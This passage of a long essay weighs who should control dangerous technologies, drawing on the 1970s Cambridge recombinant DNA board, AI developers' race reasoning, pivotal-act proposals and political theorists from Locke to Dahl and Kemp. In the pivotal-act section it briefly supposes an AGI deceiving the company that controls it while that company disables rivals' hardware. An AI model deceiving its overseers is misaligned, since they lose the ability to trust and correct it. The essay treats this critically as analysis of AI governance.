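The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also set up a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board concluded that the research could go ahead under rules stricter than the NIH's. For example, committees overseeing the work had to include representatives of laboratory technicians, according to the National Library of Medicine. Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed. He then joined a unanimous vote for the rules, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported.

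The residents do not seem to have known more biology than the biologists, and the disasters people feared never came. But the residents noticed things the experts had left out. Technicians faced the hazards first and had little say in the precautions. Private companies fell outside the NIH guidelines, but the city's standards covered them, according to GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). This gap was important because, as Scheffler finds, commercial work soon accounted for at least 95 per cent of all use of recombinant DNA. The rules did not drive the industry away. Greater Boston now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and Scheffler argues that firms came to value local regulation because it made the public's reaction more predictable.

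Builders' knowledge is therefore a good reason to listen to them and to protect those who warn of danger, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone which dangers matter.

### Better us than them

The founders of the leading AI companies have relied more on the claim that somebody will build the technology anyway. In May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk, in an email that litigation later made public, that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If so, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". That December they and others announced OpenAI, saying the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI added that it had to be at the cutting edge, because advocating for safety would not be enough.

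Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, justifies itself in much the same way. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 describes the company's strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

This is close to Szilard's reasoning about Germany, and it can be sound. But it requires a developer to judge that it is more careful than its rivals and that its entry will not make them hurry, and a developer is badly placed to make either judgement.

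Suppose two developers are racing, and each thinks its own system would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 30 per cent chance. Hurrying adds 5 percentage points to the risk from either system. If both go at the same pace, they are equally likely to finish first, but if only one hurries, it has a 90 per cent chance of finishing first. On these invented figures, each developer would estimate that hurrying lowers the overall risk whatever its rival does, yet both would estimate a higher risk if both hurried than if neither did.

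| Who hurries | Risk as the first developer sees it | Risk if both are really as careful as they think |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 10% |
| Only the first | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Only the second | 32.5% | 14.5% |
| Both | 25% | 15% |

Whatever its rival does, the first developer expects to reduce the danger by hurrying. The second reasons the same way and hurries too. By their own estimates, both then face a risk of 25 per cent, up from the 20 per cent they started with. If they were wrong about each other and equally careful all along, they have raised the real danger by half. Even if the first developer was right about its rival, the outcome is worse than if neither had hurried, unless the rival would have hurried anyway. Each developer can cite the other's haste as proof that it would have hurried anyway.

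OpenAI's charter promises that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. Someone who took the argument seriously should do the same. But the promise applies only if OpenAI judges the rival to be careful enough, and a company that exists because it distrusts its rivals will not easily see one that way.

### Setting norms and buying time

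The scientists who started the pause in 1974 used the roughly seven months it gave them to devise new kinds of containment and a scale of precautions that the NIH could adopt. Anthropic attempted something similar in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. The company promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards, and hoped that competitors would copy the approach in a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within about eight months, which gives some support to the idea that a leader can set norms, though how well companies keep to them is a separate question.

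However, fear of less careful rivals weakens the norms. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and dropped its promise to halt unilaterally. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

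That may be true, but it makes the norm weakest when a reckless competitor appears, which is when people most need it. The biologists had an easier task because they were asking one another to delay a few experiments, not to give up a market, and the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules. Leaders can write a standard and show that it is workable, but Asilomar gives little reason to think they can hold rivals to it without outside help.

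### One decisive act

Some people therefore hope that a careful group will get far enough ahead to stop the race itself. Writers on AI risk call this a *pivotal act*, a single large action that turns humanity away from a dangerous path. The usual example is a company that builds safe AGI and uses it to disable everyone else's. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, sets out the reasoning in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022):

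1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build it safely lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe version.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware.

Critch accepts the first step and also the second, except that he would say "the world" lets the projects continue. This change in wording matters to his case because a company with a safe AGI would not have to stop the others by itself. Before reaching that point, it would probably develop surprising abilities that it could show to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

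He also argues that planning such an act does harm even if nobody carries it out. The company would need to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, and other institutions would stop cooperating with it. As it grew, its staff would suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. People who left would talk, and competitors would learn that the company was prepared to invade their property. Those competitors would fear for their safety and take more risks to build AGI first. If the company gained a decisive lead, it would be under pressure to act before anyone could stop it, using an AGI that might be deceiving it.

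Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI companies planning to do it themselves. In his follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that many people and institutions could achieve the same change through many smaller steps, which would require more coordination but carry less extreme risks.

One reader answered that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", and that people who favour pivotal acts are mostly just pessimistic about persuading governments in time. A contributor to *Pivotal acts means something specific* adds that general warnings against heroic solutions do not show whether AI is the exception. Both replies have some force, but neither answers Critch's point about intentions. Even if governments are slow to act, a company's secret plan to attack its competitors is likely to make those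 competitors more reckless. Pessimism about governments also looks less justified than it did in 2022. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd, a writer on AI alignment, takes the American government's shutdown of Anthropic's Fable model as a sign that governments are rapidly recognising the security risks.

### Would total power improve a person?

In that essay, Herd mainly considers what would happen after somebody had won. He imagines one person, with no rivals left, in control of an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human. He puts the chance of good or very good results at 90 to 99 per cent, although most people assume such a ruler would be terrible.

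Herd argues that past rulers behaved badly largely because they were insecure, ill-informed or short of resources. A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured. Advisers flattered dictators and hid failures from them. One Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Leopold II of Belgium brutalized the Congolese for rubber. Herd argues that a ruler with a loyal and honest artificial superintelligence would have nothing to fear, would hear the truth, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself. He writes that "secure power probably purifies," because he thinks most people have more goodwill than malice and would behave well in such conditions, gradually becoming better people.

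Herd developed the argument in a debate with a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it. They exchanged about ten rounds of private drafts before publishing their joint LessWrong post on the dangers of an AI that answers only to one person or a small group. In cousin_it's view, the best evidence is how the same ruler treats different subjects. Leopold was good to the Belgians and monstrous to the Congolese, so how much power he had over each seems to have mattered more than his character. A ruler with an ASI would not need to exploit people, but he would not need them for anything else either. The early United States had little need of Native Americans, and that did not protect them. Even a generous ruler might impose his religion or ideology. Rulers also tend to want advisers who agree with them, so he might well demand a flattering AI and lose touch with reality.

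Herd replies that a ruler would have to ask for flattery explicitly and would remember doing so. Yet he concedes in a footnote that leaders collect sycophants, avoid people who raise painful questions, and may for the same reason order their ASI to be sycophantic. One commenter compares the ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and meets no difficulty unless he requests it. Such a child might turn out well, but nobody would count on it. Another calls Herd's case a version of "the real dictatorship has never been tried" and objects that ordinary wickedness consists of harming people for a small profit.

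That last remark is unfair to Herd in one respect, because someone who would not give up a tenth of his income to help strangers might still give up a billionth, and such abundance would be new. But if no ruler has ever held secure, absolute power, there is no historical evidence that such power improves people either. Comfortable ordinary people still live among others who can refuse them, leave them or take them to court, and it is hard to know how much of their decency depends on that.

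Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible person taking control of an ASI at 1 to 10 per cent, and nobody could then remove that person. His own premises imply worse odds. He accepts that malevolent people are overrepresented in high positions and that competition for power corrupts people, and whoever gained control of an ASI would have just won the fiercest such competition in history.

Herd regards this as a gamble to take only if the alternative is worse. He fears that if most people had AI capable of inventing weapons, defenders would have to win against every new kind of attack, and the most vicious attacker might win everything. In cousin_it's view, defences would improve along with the weapons. Both would rather nobody built an obedient superintelligence. If somebody does, Herd would prefer a small cooperative group to a single ruler, because the group could outvote an exceptionally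 bad member. He thinks it would be much better still if the public could direct the group.

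## The case for relying only on power that can be checked

John Locke thought that people who submit to an absolute ruler for fear of their neighbours exchange a smaller danger for a greater one. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he wrote that they guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". His main target was Robert Filmer, who traced the authority of kings back to Adam, but the argument applies equally to Hobbes.

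According to Locke, life without government is so bad because two people in a dispute have no judge above them both. An absolute ruler provides a judge for disputes among his subjects, but there is still no judge for disputes between a subject and the ruler, so the ruler remains in a state of nature with everyone he rules. His subjects are worse off than they were without government, because he now has an army and they have given up the right to defend themselves. Locke grants that the ruler will usually stop his subjects from killing one another, but compares this to what an owner does for his working animals.

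Locke also had an answer to Herd's suggestion that secure power purifies people. He wrote that anyone who believes absolute power "purifies men's blood" need only read history to see otherwise. He supposed that early peoples had often trusted one good man without conditions, mostly because they needed a general. In his account, trouble came when worse successors inherited the same powers, so people moved lawmaking into assemblies, whose members had to obey the laws they made.

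The comparison with lions depends on how much harm a polecat can do. Elsewhere in the treatise, Locke says that one man who commands 100,000 is more to be feared than 100,000 separate men. That is true as long as a person needs followers to kill on a large scale, but it would be false in a world with Bostrom's easy bomb. People in that world would need strong protection from both their neighbours and their protectors.

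### Designing for knaves

Hume argued in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741) that a constitution should work even if everyone in office is a knave who cares only for his private interest, a maxim he took from earlier political writers. Its designer should arrange offices so that private interest serves the public. Otherwise people have no security except the goodwill of their rulers, which Hume counted as no security at all.

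Hume knew that most people are not knaves, and he found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics, which is false in fact". His explanation was that honour restrains a person who acts alone, but a party member can count on his colleagues to approve of whatever helps the party, and he soon learns to ignore his opponents. Something similar could happen in a company that sees itself as the careful competitor in a race. An employee who would never cheat for his own profit might cheat to keep the company ahead of a reckless rival, and his colleagues might approve.

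Hume also noticed that legal powers can be a poor guide to what restrains people. The House of Commons of his day had the legal power to take over the British state, since it alone granted money and the royal veto had become a formality. Hume thought it held back because the Crown had many offices to give away and enough members wanted one. Critics called this corruption, but he considered some of it necessary to the constitution. Anyone assessing a check therefore has to ask what the checkers stand to gain as well as what the law allows them to do.

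Alexander Hamilton, later one of the framers of the American constitution, took the maxim straight from Hume's essay. Madison, in *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788 to defend the proposed constitution, described how to build a government on much the same assumption. He thought that written limits on each branch of government would not hold by themselves, so the branches had to keep one another in place. He wanted four things:

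- The members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another.
- They should not control one another's pay.
- Each branch should have legal means of resisting the others.
- Its members should have personal motives to use those means, so that an official who defends his office also advances himself.

"Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", Madison wrote in Federalist No. 51. Because the branches could not be equally strong, he wanted to divide the legislature, which was the strongest, and fortify the executive. He doubted that an absolute veto was the right way to fortify it, because a president might lack the nerve to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis. He also held that each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. He made an exception for judges, who need special qualifications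 and whose permanent tenure soon frees them from gratitude to whoever chose them. The same exception would suit a technical regulator. But a safety board whose members the head of an AI project appoints and pays would fail Madison's conditions of independence in appointment and pay, however able they were.

Madison wanted a government strong enough to control the governed, but he wrote that it must then be made to control itself. The American system divided power between the states and the union, then divided it again within each. He called this arrangement a double security.

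In 1945 the philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, blamed Plato for making "Who should rule?" the central question of politics. That question invites answers such as "the wisest" or "the best", which hardly anyone can disagree with. Popper wanted to ask instead how to organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. Altman was asking Plato's question when he hoped that someone other than Google would develop AI first.

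Popper thought rulers had rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, and that it was madness to rely entirely on finding excellent ones. He also thought every answer to Plato's question of who should rule could undermine itself. The wisest man might decide that the best man should rule, the best might hand power to the majority, and the majority might vote for a tyrant. He defined democracy as a system in which people can dismiss their government without bloodshed. He preferred a bad policy in a democracy to rule by a wise tyrant, so long as people could still work for peaceful change.

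That proviso matters a lot when the danger is a catastrophe. If voters permit a technology that destroys their civilization, they cannot correct the mistake at the next election. But giving power that cannot be taken back to a ruler who promises to prevent the catastrophe could also be a permanent mistake.

Popper found it somewhat reassuring that even the most powerful tyrant depends on secret police, henchmen and hangmen, who can bargain with him. He added that this would hold only while no one man could gather enough physical power to dominate everyone else. Machines able to do the hangmen's work might give one man that much power.

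### A kind master is still a master

Hume and Madison worried about what unchecked rulers would probably do, but the philosopher Philip Pettit objects to unchecked power even when its holder does nothing wrong. *Was Karl Popper a Civic Republican?* (Buráň, 2025) explains this objection with examples from Pettit and his fellow republican Quentin Skinner. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald adores his wife Nora and lets her spend and do whatever she likes. But nineteenth-century law would let him take this freedom away at any time, and she could not stop him. Slaves in Roman comedies boast that a kind or stupid master leaves them freer than citizens, a claim Roman audiences found hilarious. Pettit also describes a corridor of unlocked doors with a doorman who can lock any of them whenever he pleases.

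*Domination* means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it does not. Pettit thinks freedom is the absence of domination, and that people need to know they are protected from it. An employer or a violent neighbour can also dominate people, so he does not conclude that governments should leave people alone. In his view, a government can interfere without dominating if the people affected share equally in controlling how it does so. Majority voting can permanently exclude some people from that control, so he adds courts, ombudsmen and other watchdogs.

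Madison wrote that angels would need no government. Popper disagreed in a 1954 lecture that Buráň quotes. He said that without a government, even if nobody ever harmed anybody, the weak would have no legal right to be left in peace and would owe the strong gratitude for their kindness.

Domination is the objection that would remain if Herd's all-powerful ruler turned out to be as benevolent as Herd expects. It is hard to say how much weight it deserves. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that a despot like Frederick the Great could leave his subjects a wide area of liberty, and someone who would otherwise die in an engineered pandemic might sensibly accept a kind master. Domination alone seems unlikely to outweigh a danger of that size. It matters much more when a properly controlled protector could do nearly as well, because it is then a reason to choose that protector even over an uncontrolled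 one with a perfect record.

Pettit's condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because an American government fully accountable to its own voters would still dominate everyone else if it alone could permit or forbid a technology worldwide.

### Nuclear experts as guardians

Plato wanted qualified people to rule on behalf of others who did not control them. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this *guardianship* and thought that no policy supported it better than nuclear weapons policy. He set out the case in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* and presented the core of it in *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985), a lecture he gave in Chile. The case is that few subjects are as complicated as nuclear weapons, none could affect so many people so badly, and a small number of scientists, officers and officials have spent their careers on the subject.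 A true guardian would need moral understanding, knowledge of how to achieve good results, and the will to pursue the public good over his own.

Dahl replies that the central decisions are moral as well as technical. Somebody has to decide whether to threaten a war that nobody could rightly fight, what to target, and whether to retaliate after their own cities are destroyed. In a 1962 war game held by the German defence ministry, there were between 10 and 15 million simulated deaths, although the players chose only military targets. A weapons expert may predict such a figure better than a priest or a plumber can, but his training does not equip him to judge whether it is acceptable, and may even dull his moral sense.

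The technical record did not impress him either. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did, which made arms control harder. In 1982 the command centre that warned of attacks still lacked reliable emergency power. The officer in charge of the "Football", the locked briefcase with the president's launch codes, later wrote that no president he served could open it. If the aide carrying it had had a heart attack, somebody would have had to blow it open.

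Even with good estimates, the choice between risks is partly moral. Dahl compares two nuclear strategies. The first will probably prevent war, but if it fails, nearly every American will die. The second makes war more likely but less deadly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first carries a 10 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone and the second a 40 per cent chance of a war that kills a quarter of the population. Both strategies have an expected loss of 10 per cent of the population. Experts can refine these numbers, but they have no special authority on how much worse it would be to lose everyone than to lose a quarter.

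He also cites experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the experimenters reworded the same choice, most people took the gamble, and sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones. This undermines the claim that experts choose more rationally, but it gives no reason to think ordinary citizens choose well.

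A further objection is that guardians would not hold delegated authority. Voters can take back a decision they have delegated, but Dahl argues that people who hand themselves over to guardians give up that right and can recover it only by revolution.

*Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (Dahl, 1987) takes another proposal from the same book, this one meant to make citizens better judges. A "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, would study one major issue for a year and then rank the options. Its members would meet remotely, with help from a committee of scholars appointed by professional associations rather than the government. They could not make law, but officials who disagreed with them would have to explain why. Dahl worried that the scholars might be the guardians in disguise, since whoever prepares the options has a good deal of influence over the ranking.

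The Cambridge review board of 1976 is somewhat encouraging, because the residents on it learned enough about recombinant DNA to improve on the experts' rules. But the city council could turn their advice into local law. Officials could respond to a minipopulus's ranking by publishing an explanation and continuing as before, so the minipopulus would work as a check only if other people were ready to punish officials for ignoring it.

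### Between anarchy and hierarchy

Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, applied this tradition to relations between states in *Bounding Power* (2007). He starts from the fact that human bodies are easy to destroy. This leaves people in danger both under anarchy, where nobody has the authority to restrain anyone, and under hierarchy, where somebody restrains everyone else but nobody restrains him. Hobbes concentrated on the first danger and Locke's lions represent the second, but Deudney thinks a theory of security has to guard against both.

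The danger of anarchy depends on what Deudney calls *violence interdependence*, meaning how easily people in different places can do one another serious harm. Geography and technology determine it. Two villages on opposite sides of a mountain range may manage without a common government, but two households in the same street probably cannot. As weapons reach further and destroy more, the area over which anarchy is intolerable grows. Nuclear missiles have removed most of the protection that distance and walls once gave, and Deudney thinks the whole planet is now in the position of Hobbes's quarrelling neighbours.

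This does not mean the world needs one ruler. The subjects of a world despot would have nowhere to flee and no foreign power to help them. Anarchy and hierarchy can also reinforce each other, because states that fear invasion build standing armies and strong executives, which then threaten those states' own citizens.

Deudney calls his alternative *negarchy*, an order in which the parts restrain one another firmly enough to prevent both dangers. The parts share institutions that can settle disputes, but each keeps the power to block the others. His main example is the United States from 1787 to 1861. The states gave up the right to make treaties and wage war separately, and the union could organize their common defence. But the union kept only a small standing army, and state militias held much of the country's armed strength, so the central government could not easily conquer its members.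 For the nuclear age, he favours far-reaching arms control over a world state with its own arsenal. Under this kind of arms control, states would bind one another's forces.

The example is only partly reassuring. The union protected slavery, so the states' restraint toward one another left millions of people under masters with almost unlimited power, and in 1861 the union collapsed into civil war. It had also begun under favourable conditions. The states shared a language and a recent struggle for independence, and an ocean separated them from Europe's armies. The United States and the Soviet Union had far fewer such advantages in 1946.

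Popper wrote near the end of the Second World War that controlling international crime was "really not so difficult" once people faced the problem rationally. Baruch's plan stalled the following year because neither side would accept restraints first. An order like Deudney's would face the same obstacle.

Restraint between states would not stop a lone murderer with a pathogen. Governments would still have to police individuals, and a system like Deudney's could only affect who controls the police.

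### Who guards the guardians?

Every scheme of this kind faces Hobbes's objection that judging the ruler would take an endless chain of judges. The Roman poet Juvenal had raised the same problem when he asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon thought it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) thought the daily newspapers showed that Glaucon was wrong, but he did not accept that the chain must be endless.

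Hurwicz had helped found mechanism design, which studies how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. He distinguished the game that the rules describe from the "true game", which includes illegal moves. Well-written rules can ensure that nobody gains by switching from one legal move to another, but somebody may still gain by cheating. Enforcement works when cheating is less attractive than obeying. The enforcers are also players who can cheat, so they need reasons to obey too.

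Some rules need no human guard. Spikes in a car park, for example, slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. Other rules depend on what Hurwicz calls "intervenors", people who will not take part in corruption and have enough power or standing to discourage it in others. He thinks such people exist but are rare. Voters can also act as the final guard by removing officials who tolerate corrupt subordinates.

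Ordinary ambition may be enough to make officials act against corruption. In one case he describes, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed part of it to their own supervisors. Senior judicial officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation. They had not been elected and need not have been unusually virtuous, since the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

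The guards can also watch one another. In Hurwicz's simplest example, the first guard watches a treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Every guard is watched without anyone being placed at the top. This is a better answer to Hobbes than adding another layer of supervisors, and it resembles what Madison wanted from the branches of government. However, it assumes that being watched makes people honest, and three guards who can all be bribed may divide the treasure among themselves.

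More guards make a conspiracy harder, because each conspirator's share shrinks and an honest person is more likely to be among them. If one person in ten would refuse any bribe, the chance that every guard is corruptible is 0.9 raised to the number of guards, or 73 per cent for three guards, 35 per cent for ten and 12 per cent for twenty. But this assumes the guards are chosen at random. A single employer who wants a conspiracy can hire twenty people who will join it, which is why Madison cared so much about appointments.

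A guard's incentive to expose a theft also depends on what is being stolen. A guard who exposes a theft of money can expect a reward from whoever remains in charge, but nobody may be left to reward him if the treasure is a weapon that would put its owners beyond punishment. Checks on such a technology therefore have to work before anyone gains full control of it.

### Secrecy, speed and collusion

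Checks work badly when the checkers cannot see what is happening. In a 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), Dahl called it scarcely debatable that democratic politics worked badly for decisions about atomic energy. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Kennette Benedict, writing for the foundation Ploughshares, argues that since 1945 citizens and most elected representatives have lost any accepted part in such decisions. Van Buuren goes further in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, concluding that no account of what nuclear strategy requires makes the weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy. The conflicts she examines include secrecy, concentrated executive power and the limits on agreeing a strategy in advance.

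A common compromise is to share secrets with a few people who have security clearances, such as members of a legislative committee. That preserves some oversight, but the group is small, and the officials under scrutiny may have a say in who joins it. How much secrecy is justified depends largely on the information. Bostrom's recipe for an easy bomb would be dangerous in anyone's hands, but the public could learn who may order a launch, or how often warning systems fail, without learning how to build anything. Officials have an obvious interest in treating both kinds of information as equally dangerous.

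Speed is a more serious difficulty. Locke himself wrote that war "admits not of plurality of governors", and a missile attack may leave only minutes for a decision. This is a reason to let one person respond to an attack already under way. But the president also has sole authority to start a nuclear war, a decision that would usually leave time to get others' agreement.

The same distinction helps with other technologies. A police officer may have to immediately stop someone from releasing a pathogen and justify it to a court later, whereas a laboratory can usually wait for permission to begin a dangerous experiment. Rules can allow any one of several people to halt a project while requiring all of them to approve its start. This leads to more false alarms, and someone who can halt a project can demand favours for not doing so.

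Collusion may be the hardest problem. Madison tied an official's ambition to his office, but an official whose next job depends on his party may gain more by protecting a colleague in another branch than by exposing him. A regulator who hopes to work in the industry has a similar reason to be lenient. This can lead to *capture*, in which an agency serves the companies it regulates instead of the public.

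The natural remedy is to choose checkers who gain nothing from the project's success, such as its competitors or likely victims. But during an arms race, nearly everyone in a country may want the national project to win, including the legislators and judges who are supposed to restrain it. The people with the strongest motive to expose it may be foreigners, to whom governments are usually most reluctant to give access.

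### AI as a fourth power

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose extending the separation of powers to AI itself. They argue that lawmakers keep treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, although some systems already screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and select what people read with little human involvement. They would count such systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The systems would qualify because of their position and effects, as companies do, and the proposal does not claim that AI is conscious or a legal person.

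Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues track five kinds of power among the four actors: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. They want a federal arrangement with many centres of authority, in which the four actors continually check one another. They confine the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies, because it needs institutions that can already divide power. They also point out that regulators concentrate on AI systems at deployment or later, after developers have made the choices that are hardest to undo.

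It is less clear that an AI system can be a separate power in Madison's sense. He wanted each branch to have a will of its own and little say in choosing the members of the others. A company trains its AI system, sets its aims and can replace it, so the system depends on the company more than any judge depends on a president. Counting the two as separate powers could make the company's power look more divided than it is. A system that acquired its own aims would be independent in this sense, but designers would still need rewards and penalties that gave it a reason to stay within its role. Madison could assume that a senator wanted to keep his seat, but nobody knows as much about what such a system would want.

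## The case for dispersed protection and self-governing groups

Madison and Deudney wanted to divide power among institutions that would each stay strong. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is more suspicious of strong institutions because he thinks they create most of the danger. In a BBC article quoted by the centre, he traces nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, "secretive, unchecked, power".

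People who share this suspicion have to find protection elsewhere. They propose alternatives such as citizen juries, communities that police themselves, and inventions that protect their users. They disagree sharply about whether to slow invention or speed it up.

### Who makes the danger

Kemp gives the history behind his claim in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which draws on 324 cases from the Bronze Age to modern Somalia, according to The Irish Times' review (2025). He calls a society a "Goliath" if it is made up of hierarchies enforced by violence, such as masters over slaves and rulers over subjects. On the podcast The Great Simplification, he said that the first Goliaths arose where wealth was easy to see, steal and store, where a few people could monopolize the best weapons, and where everyone else found it hard to leave. Papua New Guinea began farming at about the same time as Egypt but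 never formed a state. Kemp argues that this is because bananas and yams soon rot, whereas a ruler can seize wheat and keep it for years.

He fears that a "Silicon Goliath" will come next, in which data replaces grain, autonomous weapons replace bronze swords, and mass surveillance replaces the rivers and deserts that once confined people.

Penguin, his publisher, names the fossil fuel industry, big tech and military-industrial complexes as the present culprits. *Who shapes global risk?* (Jehn, 2026) shows how few actors are involved. The United States and Russia own almost 90 per cent of nuclear weapons, six countries hold 80 per cent of fossil fuel reserves, and very few companies build powerful new AI models.

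The case is strongest for nuclear weapons, since only nuclear-armed states can start a nuclear war. It is weaker for climate change. Jehn attributes most carbon emissions to about 100 producers, but much of that carbon comes from fuel their customers burned. Podcast host Nate Hagens told Kemp that the oil companies are "the pushers" and everyone else the users. Kemp replied that the companies had worked for decades to hide the harm. That makes them more to blame than a motorist, but a government that closed them would still have to deal with motorists' demand for fuel.

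Terrorists do not seem to be an exception to Kemp's claim. Jehn reports that a 2023 literature search by Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman found no group with both the wish and the ability to destroy humanity. He also describes a model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson of why biological attacks are hard. An attacker has to have a workable idea, build it, test it, avoid capture and spread it worldwide, and a failure at any step ends the plot. Powerful attackers are rarer but much more likely to complete every step.

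Suppose, for illustration, that causing a catastrophe takes six steps, and a lone attacker has a 10 per cent chance of completing each. One attempt in a million would succeed, so 100,000 attackers would produce an average of 0.1 catastrophes. Two state programmes with an 80 per cent chance at each step would produce about 0.5. But if better tools raised the lone attacker's chance at each step to 30 per cent, the same 100,000 people would produce about 73. Sandberg and Nelson accept that the balance could shift this way. Kemp may therefore be right about who creates most of the danger today, even if the vulnerable world Bostrom describes comes later.

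### Dangerous responses

The measures a protector takes can also do harm. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call this *response risk*, a term from climate science. They argue that fear lets governments escape their usual limits, and that fear of human extinction could justify almost anything. Emergency powers helped turn the Roman Republic into an empire and the Weimar Republic into Nazi Germany. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions later supported the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to build an enormous system of secrecy and to let one person order a launch. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead 25 minutes later.

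These examples show that the danger is real, but not how common it is, because Cremer and Kemp chose cases that ended badly. Rome, for example, appointed dictators for short emergencies for about three centuries, and they normally gave the power back. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for each disaster's size and severity. This suggests that emergency powers may do harm, but a government may also use more of them because its response is already failing.

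Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, applied a similar argument to Bostrom's proposals in a 2022 essay. He argued that a global surveillance state would have to stay in power for centuries to prevent dangerous inventions for that long, so it would treat opposition as a threat to humanity. Tabarrok thinks at least 15 per cent of people would strongly resent such a government. If it killed them all, it would itself cause devastation by Bostrom's definition.

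A world government would also have reasons to suppress harmless inventions. In feudal Europe, new merchants and industrialists demanded political influence at the expense of landowners. A world government that remembered this might prefer a poor and static society to a rich one full of rivals. But it would want the most dangerous technologies for itself. It would have the AI that runs Bostrom's Panopticon, and it might also keep nuclear weapons, as he suggests, to deter any state from breaking away. Tabarrok points out that some of the deadliest wars in history were civil wars, so abolishing foreign states would not make those weapons safe.

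His last argument is that interest groups could capture a world government and win even larger subsidies than they get from national ones. Governments already subsidize farming and fossil fuels at the public's expense, because a small group gains a lot from each subsidy and everyone else loses too little to fight it. A world government could spread the cost over eight billion people, so a subsidy of $80 billion would cost each person only $10.

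Tabarrok is partly attacking a position nobody defended, since Bostrom had already conceded that a world government might be captured and did not recommend building the surveillance system. But Tabarrok usefully distinguishes being able to prevent a catastrophe from wanting to. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make some problems trivial because it could simply prohibit the dangerous act. Existing governments, however, choose to subsidize many harmful things they could prohibit within their own borders. Tabarrok accepts narrower measures, including international agreements and monitoring that restrain nuclear weapons.

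### Juries over weapons and oil

Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to discuss and approve policies meant to reduce catastrophic risk, since they will live with the results. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's finding that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. They also argue that voters are unlikely to tolerate risks that could kill a large share of them.

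Kemp would go further and put randomly chosen citizens in charge of particular decisions. He imagines a jury overseeing Exxon in the 1980s, when the company concealed what it knew about climate change, and another deciding in 1945 whether to test the first atomic bomb. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Germany had already surrendered. Kemp is confident that both juries would have refused.

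He is probably right about Exxon, because the jurors would have had no shares to protect. The case of the bomb is much less clear, because the United States was still fighting Japan. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of dropping atomic bombs on Japanese cities. A jury that heard evidence about the atmosphere for several weeks might have been more cautious, but it would also have heard from generals planning an invasion. Hong and Page's result about diverse groups does not settle the matter either, because it assumes that everyone is trying to solve the same problem and agrees on what counts as a better answer. People often disagree about what counts as better, as Dahl argued about nuclear strategy.

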